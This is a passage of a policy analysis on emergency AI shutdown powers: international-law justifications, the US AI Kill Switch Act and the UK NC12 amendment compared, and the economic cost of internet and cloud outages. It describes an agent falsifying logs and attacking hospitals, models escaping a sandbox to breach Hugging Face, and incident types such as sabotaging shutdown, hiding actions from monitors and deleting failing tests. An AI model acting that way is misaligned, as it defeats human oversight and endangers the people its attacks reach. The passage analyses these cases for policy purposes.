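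*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a basis for that complaint by arguing that a state's duty to protect life extends to threats that begin on its territory and cross a border, including a misaligned AI that humans no longer control. It draws on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' rulings on environmental harm, which do not bind the United States or any country outside the Americas. A related customary duty forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to harm another state, but the British and American governments have doubted that this is a settled rule for cyber operations.

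A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 percent of the two countries' shared stretch of the river after Hungary abandoned the works. Hungary had broken the treaty, but the court still ruled that the diversion was disproportionate. Cutting off the host's entire internet because the host was slow to close one building would be open to the same objection.

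Self-defense is the only one of these justifications that would allow bombing the data center without the Council's approval. It requires an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Most states judge whether an operation is an armed attack by its scale and effects. An agent that killed many people by interfering with a power grid might meet that test, but theft from a few hundred companies would not.

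Some governments claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. In a note for the Georgetown Journal of International Law, Terranova (2023) suggests dropping "unable" from this doctrine. That seems wise for AI, since many cooperative governments would be unable to stop a capable agent within hours. Mexico and Brazil have objected to the doctrine altogether.

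### Human-rights limits

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people affected by a shutdown, including those in the country that orders it. The United States, Britain and India are parties. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or public health. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, adds that the restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive one that would work. Disconnecting a region, or withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people use to find information, would need much stronger reasons than stopping one company's hacking agent, which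 would hardly affect anyone's free expression.

Article 4 allows a state to suspend, or "derogate from", some of these duties in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". Any measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN secretary-general, which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

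A government cannot suspend the right to life even in an emergency, so it would have to consider patients who depend on the systems it planned to switch off. Properly proclaiming an emergency at home can allow it to suspend some other rights (derogation), but does not excuse it from its other international obligations. It would still need a separate justification for breaking into a foreign data center.

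It is unclear whether the government would have any obligations under the Covenant to people abroad who lost service because of the government's operation. The committee thinks the Covenant can protect people outside a state's territory, but the United States has long maintained that it does not.

### When the host doubts the evidence

Suppose an AI agent is disrupting hospitals in state A. Investigators there trace it to a colocation center in state B, and A's government asks B to switch off the whole building within two hours. A sends network addresses and some records of the attacks, but withholds the rest to protect its intelligence sources.

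B's officials call the building's operator. The tenant pays its bills, and its logs show nothing unusual because the agent has falsified them. The tenant competes with a company in A, so B's officials wonder whether A is exaggerating. Forty other tenants use the building, and one of them processes B's pension payments.

B would be entitled to hesitate, but not to ignore the request. It could sensibly offer a smaller step that is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting that tenant's servers for six hours, preserving copies of their contents and letting a few of A's engineers examine them alongside its own. If A's evidence is right, the agent would lose the use of those machines while both governments decide what to do next, and a mistake would lose the tenant an afternoon's work.

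If B makes that offer and it would stop the attacks, A cannot plead necessity for breaking in, because that is no longer the only way to stop them. On its own networks, A can still block traffic from the building.

If B refuses even to investigate, and patients in A are in immediate danger, A has a respectable case for a remote operation against the tenant's servers alone. Its case is weaker if the operation also disables the pension system, or if A's own policies helped create the agent. It would be weaker still if no hospital had yet been attacked and A had only a forecast of an attack.

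A would also have to consider that it might be wrong. Even if it showed that it had relied on the best evidence available at the time, a court might decide that it had never established a peril. A would then owe B compensation for an unlawful intrusion, and B would have its own grounds for countermeasures. B could also fairly ask to see the evidence that A had withheld.

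## What would the proposed AI shutdown laws change?

Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed powers specifically for AI emergencies. The American bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its own model, so officials would no longer have to rely on a broad reading of a law about radio stations or electricity shortages. The British amendment would let a minister close the data center where a model runs. Neither proposal clearly covers the hypothetical agent on leased servers, and the American bill may not even cover the July breach that its sponsors cite to support it.

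### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The draft text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a tracking service's summary of the introduced bill, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft.

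The secretary of homeland security would decide, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's.

An order could go only to a "covered entity", which in practice means a large AI company. The company's system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

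As written, the revenue test suits established products much better than new ones, and it could exempt the newest models. Anthropic, for example, earned nothing in 2025 from Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. A court might still treat all the Claude models as one technology. The department could also change the definition, which it would have to update within 90 days of the bill's passage and every year after that.

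Every covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from running, end all access to it, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

The bill gives the secretary no power over utilities, network operators or colocation centers. In the hypothetical case, the firm that runs the agent doesn't sell it and probably earns far too little to be covered. The building's operator isn't an AI company. The developer might be covered because of its other sales, but it cannot switch off the firm's copy. The bill would help only if the duty to keep an off switch applied to copies that customers run under license, and the text is unclear on whether it does.

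### Four kinds of incident

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
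- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that disobeys instructions while working on critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission.

Of the incidents the bill covers, only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test to make its work look finished, and hide this from the software that monitors it. Its developer would have to report a covered incident, because the agent pursued an unintended goal and concealed an action. By contrast, RAND's definition of loss of control requires potentially catastrophic consequences. No sensible secretary would shut down a popular model over a deleted test, but the bill relies on the secretary's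 judgment and a short rule on proportionality to prevent it.

Under that rule, the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This should prevent a drastic response to a trivial event. But the rule does not require the secretary to choose the mildest effective measure, or to consider how a shutdown would affect the model's other users, as a full proportionality test would.

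The bill deals with those concerns only where it tells the department to write rules about the controls companies must maintain. The department would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Congress could easily add the same considerations to the section on emergency orders.

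The bill would not have authorized the government's action against Anthropic in June, because feared misuse is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers. The Commerce Department could still use export controls in a similar case, because the bill does not change them. AI companies would therefore have a clearer procedure for shutdowns over those four kinds of incident, but could still face shutdowns over feared misuse, the kind that has actually happened.

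### Deadlines, appeals and penalties

A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. That is far too long if the government might need to act within hours, although the secretary could give an order without waiting for the report.

A company that receives an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity data, and warn users where it can. The department would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

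The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill gives no such right to a hospital or business that has lost its AI service.

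An order also has no expiry date, unlike American grid emergency orders and Indian internet suspensions, which last at most 15 days at a time. A mistaken order would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court intervened. Because the government would not have to renew the order, it would never have to show that the danger still existed.

After a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for neglecting its off switch or failing to report an incident, and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. It could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which might be more useful when time is short. A fine of $20 million a day would matter even to the largest developers, unlike the small fine in the old wartime communications law.

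### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the "last-resort powers" in new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives.

UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow ministers to make regulations creating a shutdown power, but would not create one itself. Under those regulations, the secretary of state could order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system used or deployed by one, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

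To use this power, the minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, serious damage to national security or defense, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI need not have acted autonomously, so the power would also cover attacks by people using the AI.

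The two uses of "reasonable" make the test easier to meet than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A minister wouldn't have to be sure that the AI was responsible or that disaster would follow. But a compromise would already have to be under way, so the minister couldn't act merely because a model seemed dangerous.

A later definition causes more trouble, because it counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if the system is available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to organizations that provide essential services. The agent on leased servers works for one firm. It has broken into hospitals, but nobody has made it available to them in any normal sense. On a strict reading, the minister could not close the building to stop it.

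The same definition weakens one of ControlAI's arguments. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti said the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. A system still under development would usually have few users outside the company, so it would probably fall outside the definition until its developer released it.

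NC12 is much stronger on preparation. Operators of data centers used for AI would have to install the equipment they need to obey an order, give the minister a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency drills. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit this crime, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems.

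Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament a report giving the reasons for it. The minister would also have to try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament could criticize the order but would have no vote to cancel it. NC12 doesn't require the minister to consult anyone before making an order.

If officials stepped in, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The text grants these rights only when officials step in. An operator that officials suspected of breaking the law would therefore have an express right to compensation, but one that obeyed at once might not. Ministers could correct this when they wrote the regulations.

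| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of state, once regulations grant the power |
| What can stop | A large company's model, or some users' access to it | An AI system or an entire data center |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
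| Evidence | Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |
| Proportionality | To the incident's nature and immediacy | Not mentioned |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Challenge | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | High Court, if officials step in |
| Compensation | None mentioned | High Court may order it |
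| Drills | None required | Regular and compulsory |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Criminal offense for failing to prepare |
| Expiry | None | None |

### Testing the American bill on the Hugging Face breach

In mid-July, Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

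The models escaped the sandbox while OpenAI was measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to a company post quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The bill may still not cover the breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this breach began during a structured test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

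The government could reply that the test ended when the models left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its models were still working on the task it had set them. The government's reading seems to me more sensible, because the reason for excluding tests no longer applies once people outside the test are harmed. A company could still make a serious argument against it, possibly while officials were trying to get a model switched off.

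The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and has already earned a great deal from, but OpenAI had not offered the unreleased model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol might bring the company within the bill if the department counted it together with OpenAI's older models for the revenue test. Even then, an order about GPT-5.6 Sol would not obviously apply to the unreleased model, which was the more capable of the two.

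Even if the bill applied to both models, officials would have to decide which kind of incident had occurred. Nobody reported deaths or $100 million in damage. Loss of control fits best, since OpenAI plainly didn't intend its models to attack Hugging Face. But it did intend them to attack something, so the company could say that they were pursuing the intended goal against the wrong target.

Officials would also have needed to know which company to give the order to. If they knew no more than the public during the week before OpenAI came forward, they could have determined that an incident had occurred, but not which company to contact.

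The draft's date helps explain the poor fit. Lieu's staff had a complete text eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and seem to have written it with released products in mind. Congress could fix the bill by applying it to models that companies use only internally, and by ending the exclusion for tests as soon as a system accesses a computer without permission.

### Objections to the bills

Klaassen and Frazier complain that nobody knows who would use a kill switch, or on what. This applies less to these two texts than to the general idea, because both name an official and list conditions. Their complaint about when a shutdown would be justified still applies, because the American triggers include trivial events and exclude some serious ones. The homeland security secretary would also update the definitions every year, and so help decide which companies the secretary could later shut down.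 Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. That public support might make it easier for a secretary to expand the definitions than to narrow them.

Colgan and colleagues object in their Brown University white paper that the debate has focused on who decides, with little attention to how anyone would carry out the decision. This is largely true of the American bill. It requires companies to maintain an off switch but not to practice using it, and the department's published standards for shutting down a model would be voluntary. If a company can't comply, the bill provides only for fines and a lawsuit. NC12 answers the objection better because it provides for drills and allows officials to be sent in. Closing the whole data center would also deal with its backup generators. Neither proposal would help much once an agent had copied itself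 to many buildings.

Businesses worry about losing services they depend on, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised within days of the bill's introduction. The bill's range of milder measures and its duty to warn users are useful, but a warning helps little if the model stops an hour later. The provision for switching to a backup or an earlier version is more valuable, and the department could make it compulsory. NC12 has nothing comparable, and an order to close a data center would affect every tenant, including those that don't use AI.

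Some supporters of the bill think it would be good for business. One argued, in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that companies able to monitor and shut down their agents would release products faster and win customers. That may be true of customers that are companies choosing an AI supplier, since they would presumably want to be able to shut the systems down themselves, but they may be less keen on the government having that power.

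Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead. He said in a television interview that AI systems cannot yet seize computers on their own and resist being switched off (quoted in Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has a point about the incidents so far, since OpenAI's agents took over other people's computers but nothing suggests that the company was unable to stop them. His argument is weaker as a reason to delay, because the bill would give the department 90 days just to write its first rules, and monitoring cannot make an unwilling company act on the results.

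### A national switch for models that run abroad

The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had just proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The Commons had passed the Bill in June, evidently without NC12.

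The Cabinet Office, which leads the government's work on AI safety, replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

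This is a strong argument against relying on a block. If an agent in Virginia is attacking British hospitals, cutting off British users from the underlying model does not help the hospitals. The argument is weaker against NC12, which would let a minister close a data center in Britain, because some dangerous systems will run in Britain and the minister would then be the right person to act. Other governments might also ask Britain to shut down a data center on their behalf, and it would be awkward to have no ready means of doing so.

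The argument is also much weaker in the United States, where several leading developers are based and could withdraw a model worldwide, as Anthropic did in June.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but solved only half the problem. He thinks Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies already gives foreign governments an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. His company would benefit if the government bought more British services, but the June shutdown supports his view, since an order from Washington cost British users their access to Fable 5.

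### Britain's clause of October 2026

According to Telecompaper, the government tabled an AI clause for the Bill on October 19 to prevent further AI security incidents as well as explain past ones.

According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for refusing. It could apply to a company anywhere in the world. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data center in Britain used its model or built something on it. Smith fears that this will discourage foreign developers, and cites research that they already delay or withhold 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

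An inspection power would help a minister find out whether there are reasonable grounds to act, which NC12 requires but does not give the minister a way to check. The power would not itself allow a shutdown, but test results could also support a national security direction to a data center under clause 43 of the same Bill. A government that says it can't turn AI off would then have most of what it needed to shut down some AI, though without NC12's drills or its report to Parliament within seven days.

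Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage when members could make substantial amendments, and she expected Monday, October 26, to be the only real chance to examine it. Much of the detail will come later, in secondary legislation that the government plans to write after consulting industry.

### The American bill's prospects

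At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had 12 cosponsors by October 19, only two of them Republicans, according to PRIA. In September the Senate blocked a simpler bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but in better circumstances. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, Broadband Breakfast reported.

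A new version might get caught up in the dispute over whether federal AI law should override state law. Lieu would accept national standards only as a minimum that states could exceed. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would bar states from adding certain requirements, but one of its sponsors has since proposed letting them keep stricter rules. President Trump could also veto whatever Congress passes. He promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, though Giella thinks he might reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties still work together.

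## What do internet shutdowns and cloud outages cost an economy?

An official weighing a shutdown order can only roughly estimate its economic cost to people who have nothing to do with the AI system. No government has deliberately taken a large, rich economy offline, so the estimates come from shutdowns in poorer countries and from accidents that stopped part of a network. The usual methods put the cost of a day without the internet in the United States anywhere from $0.8 billion to about $13 billion.

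### The basic formula

Most estimates use some version of this calculation:

> Cost = daily output × share of the country affected × share of output that depends on the internet × days × (1 + knock-on effects)

Daily output is a country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) divided by 365. Suppose a country produces $1 billion a day and 5 percent of that output depends on the internet. If the whole country goes offline for three days, the direct cost is $150 million. If every dollar lost online costs other businesses another 50 cents, the total is $225 million.

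The formula assumes that the dependent 5 percent stops completely, everything else carries on, each day costs the same and nobody makes up the lost business later. The dependent share is the hardest number to find. Economists usually substitute the size of the digital economy, roughly what phone companies, online shops and similar businesses produce. That measure leaves out a steelworks, even though a shutdown may stop it from shipping anything if its orders and customs forms are online.

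### The main estimates

Egypt cut its internet for five days in 2011, during the protests against Hosni Mubarak. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, put the cost at $90 million, or $18 million a day. The blocked services made up about 3 to 4 percent of Egypt's output, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The $90 million is a minimum, because the OECD counted only lost revenue from telecom and internet services. It left out online shopping, tourism and call centers, as CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services* notes.

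In *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a Brookings Institution paper, West (2016) applied the formula to 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. For mobile shutdowns he also multiplied by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. For blocks on free apps such as WhatsApp he replaced the digital share with 0.23 percent of GDP, an estimate of what such apps added to the American economy. The 36 national internet shutdowns cost only $295 million because they lasted less than 20 days in total. Fourteen nationwide app blocks lasted much longer and cost over $1 billion.

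West then added knock-on effects of $1.54 for every dollar of direct loss, so they make up about 60 percent of his totals. The multiplier comes from a 2009 finding that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. That ratio describes how an industry supports employment over the years, and there is little reason to expect it to hold when a connection fails for a day. The formula can also produce nearly meaningless figures. West's table puts the cost of about seven hours of disruption in North Korea, where few people can go online, at $313,666.

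Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a report commissioned by Facebook, estimated the cost of a day without internet access using a study of 14 countries from 2005 to 2010. The study had found that doubling mobile data use raised the growth of output per person by half a percentage point on average. Deloitte assumed that losing all mobile data would do as much harm as doubling it did good, and divided the yearly effect by 365. It then scaled the result up to include fixed broadband.

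Deloitte estimated that a day's internet shutdown costs $23.6 million per 10 million people in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in countries with medium connectivity and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. These figures rest on the doubtful assumption that the effect of losing access can be inferred from the effect of using more data. Someone with twice as much data may just watch more video, while someone with none may be unable to work. Two other methods, based on internet-related spending and on the spread of broadband, gave $45 million and $75.2 million for highly connected countries. Deloitte preferred the lowest figure because it wanted to capture short-term effects.

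NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, offers an online calculator that automates this kind of estimate using public economic data. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* uses it to estimate that 212 major shutdowns cost $19.7 billion that year, up from $7.7 billion in 2024. Russia accounted for $11.9 billion of the 2025 total. Top10VPN campaigns against shutdowns and reviews VPNs, which people use to get around blocks.

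The global total depends on what counts as an outage. Russia let users load only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites, too little for most of them to work. Top10VPN counted this as an outage and put its cost at $3.73 billion, nearly a fifth of the total, though it calls the figure a high-level approximation. The number of shutdowns also depends on whether smaller ones are included. According to Vodafone, Access Now includes them and recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 2025, the most ever.

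Top10VPN published its last few annual totals of shutdown costs in early January, so one for 2026 may appear soon. Iran's losses alone will make it large, as NetBlocks had put them at more than $2.6 billion by May, according to Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors*.

### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

Iran cut off international internet access for about 20 days in January 2026, during protests. It cut access again after American and Israeli air strikes began on February 28. The second shutdown lasted 88 days, until May 26, and access then returned gradually (Amjadi 2026, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*).

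ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) uses the simplest form of the standard calculation. Iran produces about $1.02 billion a day and the digital economy is about 4 percent of that, so a day offline costs about $40 million. NetBlocks put the cost at $37 million a day in January, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever*. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated daily losses at $30 million to $40 million, or up to $80 million including indirect losses. The communications minister's estimate was about $38 million at the official exchange rate.

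The estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. ASL19's method depends entirely on the digital economy's share of output, and NetBlocks' method probably depends heavily on it too. Using Iran International's figure for that share, 5 to 6 percent, would raise ASL19's estimate by up to half. The minister's $38 million included side effects, and he put the loss to the core of the digital economy at only a tenth of that. The chamber's similar figure did not include side effects. In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, a senior member of an Iranian technology trade body estimated only $10 million to $15 million a day, including indirect losses. Over 88 days, these estimates of the total loss imply a range of about $0.9 billion to $7 billion.

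Payment records are better evidence because they measure actual transactions. Iran's electronic payment network handled 12.66 billion transactions during the winter, against 13.4 billion expected from past growth, according to Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026). That is a shortfall of about 6 percent. If all of it fell on the winter's 41 days of disruption, payments on those days were about 12 percent below normal.

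Even that may overstate the shutdown's effect, because unrest and air strikes also keep people from shopping. But Iran had mainly cut its links to the outside world, and domestic platforms kept working. A shutdown that also stopped domestic networks would do far more damage to payments.

Reports from individual businesses describe much larger falls. Sales at some online businesses fell by as much as 70 percent, according to Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran's digital economy to brink*. The Chamber of Commerce reported falls in revenue of 50 to 90 percent. An IT expert told Iran International that this range was too low for shops that sell only through Instagram, whose sales would drop to zero. These figures come from the worst-hit businesses, so they are consistent with a modest fall in payments nationwide.

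Foreign trade suffered, and the digital share of GDP would not capture this damage. Financial Tribune reported that in January traders could not send emails or receive shipping documents, and began to break contracts. It expected the damage to appear in official trade statistics only later.

### Afghanistan in 2025

In late September 2025, the Taliban cut off almost all internet and phone service in Afghanistan for about two days. Banks closed and flights stopped. In Deloitte's example, a poorly connected country loses 0.4 percent of its daily output in a shutdown. Afghanistan produces very roughly $50 million a day, so its loss would be about $200,000 a day, which is far too low for a country without banking or phones. Estimates based on ordinary internet use understate the loss when a shutdown also stops services that the rest of the economy depends on.

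### Accidental outages in rich countries

Accidents are the best available evidence about highly digital economies, though they stop only part of the network. On July 8, 2022, a faulty maintenance update disconnected more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, most of them for about a day. Debit cards failed across the country, even in shops that used other providers, because the payment network Interac depended on Rogers. NetBlocks put the cost at about C$142 million. Rogers also gave its customers credits worth about C$150 million, but these were a transfer and not an additional loss to the economy.

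On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though the internet itself kept working. Parametrix, which insures companies against outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights, estimated its own loss at about $500 million.

The Amazon Web Services outage of October 20, 2025 is the closest parallel to closing a large cloud facility. It began in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, a group of data centers that the company runs together. A fault in the system that tells computers where to find a database disrupted banks, games, messaging apps and many other services around the world for about 15 hours. Parametrix estimated direct losses to American companies at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models such risks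 for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Insured losses can be much lower than direct losses because many policies pay only after an outage has lasted several hours.

Company losses differ from lost GDP. A stranded Delta passenger may buy a ticket from another airline, which hurts Delta but not the country's output. Lost revenue also includes money the company would have passed on to its suppliers. The insurers' figures are therefore better evidence of which companies lost money than of how much GDP the country lost.

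On September 26, 2025, a battery fire at a data center in Daejeon destroyed 96 of the South Korean government's systems. Officials deliberately shut down another 551 as a precaution. Postal, banking and identity services failed, and after two weeks officials had restored only about a third of the affected systems. One of the destroyed systems held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files and had no backup. GDP is a poor measure of such losses because most government services have no market price.

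### A day without the internet in the United States

Deloitte's highest estimate of the cost of an internet shutdown is $23.6 million a day per 10 million people. At that rate, losing the entire internet would cost the United States, which has about 340 million people, about $0.8 billion a day. The country produces about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day, so the loss would be less than 1 percent of daily output.

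The figure is so low partly because Deloitte's rate is for countries with an average output of $43,500 per person, and American output per person is now about $91,000. If the loss rises in proportion to output, it comes to $1.7 billion a day. The table makes the same adjustment to Deloitte's other two methods and also applies West's formula, using the 6 percent digital share that he used for the United States.

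| Method | US cost per day | Share of daily output |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's rate per person | $0.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Same, adjusted for American output | $1.7 billion | 2% |
| Deloitte's internet spending method, adjusted | $3.2 billion | 4% |
| Deloitte's broadband method, adjusted | $5.4 billion | 6% |
| West's formula without knock-on effects | $5.1 billion | 6% |
| West's formula with knock-on effects | $13 billion | 15% |

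The $0.8 billion figure is almost certainly too low today. Deloitte's evidence comes from the early years of 3G phones, when few companies ran their payrolls, warehouses or tills on rented cloud servers. Parametrix estimates that American companies lost most of $0.8 billion when one Amazon region failed for less than a day, and several times as much from the CrowdStrike update. Even if half of those losses were other companies' gains, it is hard to believe that a day without any internet would cost less than the CrowdStrike update did.

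Deloitte warns that its figures may be too high for very short shutdowns, and that could be true of an hour at night. For a full working day, several billion dollars seems a more reasonable minimum. The total could be far larger if card payments and cloud services failed too. If a quarter of the country's work stopped for a day, the loss would be about $21 billion, before subtracting any work made up later.

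### What the estimates miss

People make up some lost business later. Someone who can't order a refrigerator on Tuesday will probably order it on Thursday, so a short shutdown only delays that sale, and the formula overstates the loss. But a restaurant doesn't recover the dinner sales it missed, and a delivery driver doesn't recover the day's wages.

The formula also uses the same cost for every day, while real losses usually grow as stocks run out and payments fall due. Deloitte cites a study which estimated that a hypothetical ten-day internet outage at car-parts makers in the American Midwest would cost more than $65 million, with more of the damage toward the end. After many months the daily cost may fall again as people find alternatives, which is why Top10VPN stops counting social media blocks after a year. By then, though, some businesses will have closed for good. ASL19 expects skilled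 workers to leave Iran as well, and none of the daily rates includes that.

Restarting takes time too. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta needed days to recover. Amazon fixed the original fault in about three hours, then took roughly another 12 to get everything running again. An official who orders a two-hour shutdown should therefore expect losses from much more than two hours of disruption.

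The cost of lost confidence is harder to estimate. The OECD warned that Egypt would find it "much more difficult in the future to attract foreign companies" after showing that it could cut them off. A single shutdown in a real emergency would probably damage confidence less than repeated shutdowns during protests.

### Stopping one model, one cloud region or a whole country

The cost of withdrawing one model depends mostly on how easily its users can switch to another. Most customers could probably do without Fable 5 in June because it was so new, but a model that companies had built into their products for a year would be much harder to replace.

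The standard methods don't cover this case, but lost working time gives a rough estimate. If 10 million American workers each lost half an hour a day while switching to another model, the loss would be around $500 million a day at first, since an hour of work produces about $100 on average. The loss would shrink quickly if rival models had capacity for the new users. It would last longer if the order covered several developers' models or if software had to be rewritten for a different model.

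Closing a cloud region also cuts off companies that don't use AI. The Amazon outage suggests a cost of several hundred million dollars for most of a day. A deliberate closure could cost less if the provider had time to move customers elsewhere, or more if it lasted for days. Most data centers are far smaller than a major cloud region, so closing one would usually cost much less, unless it held data that had no copy elsewhere, as in Daejeon.

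Disconnecting a national network costs the most, and exemptions reduce that cost less than one might hope. During the second shutdown, Iran sold unrestricted access to approved businesses. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports that a spokesman for the country's Guilds Chamber objected that a connected seller is of little use to customers who are offline.

A shutdown costs less when it is limited in area, duration and the services it affects. To stop cheating in exams, Jordan blocked messaging apps for no more than 90 minutes at a time, and only on a few cell towers near exam centers. The cost was too small for Top10VPN to include. Slowing the internet down is also much cheaper than cutting it off. Deloitte estimates that halving connection speeds costs 0.15 percent of daily output, which would be about $130 million a day in the United States. Slower connections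 might delay an AI agent copying its weights, but they would hardly affect one sending short commands to hospital computers.

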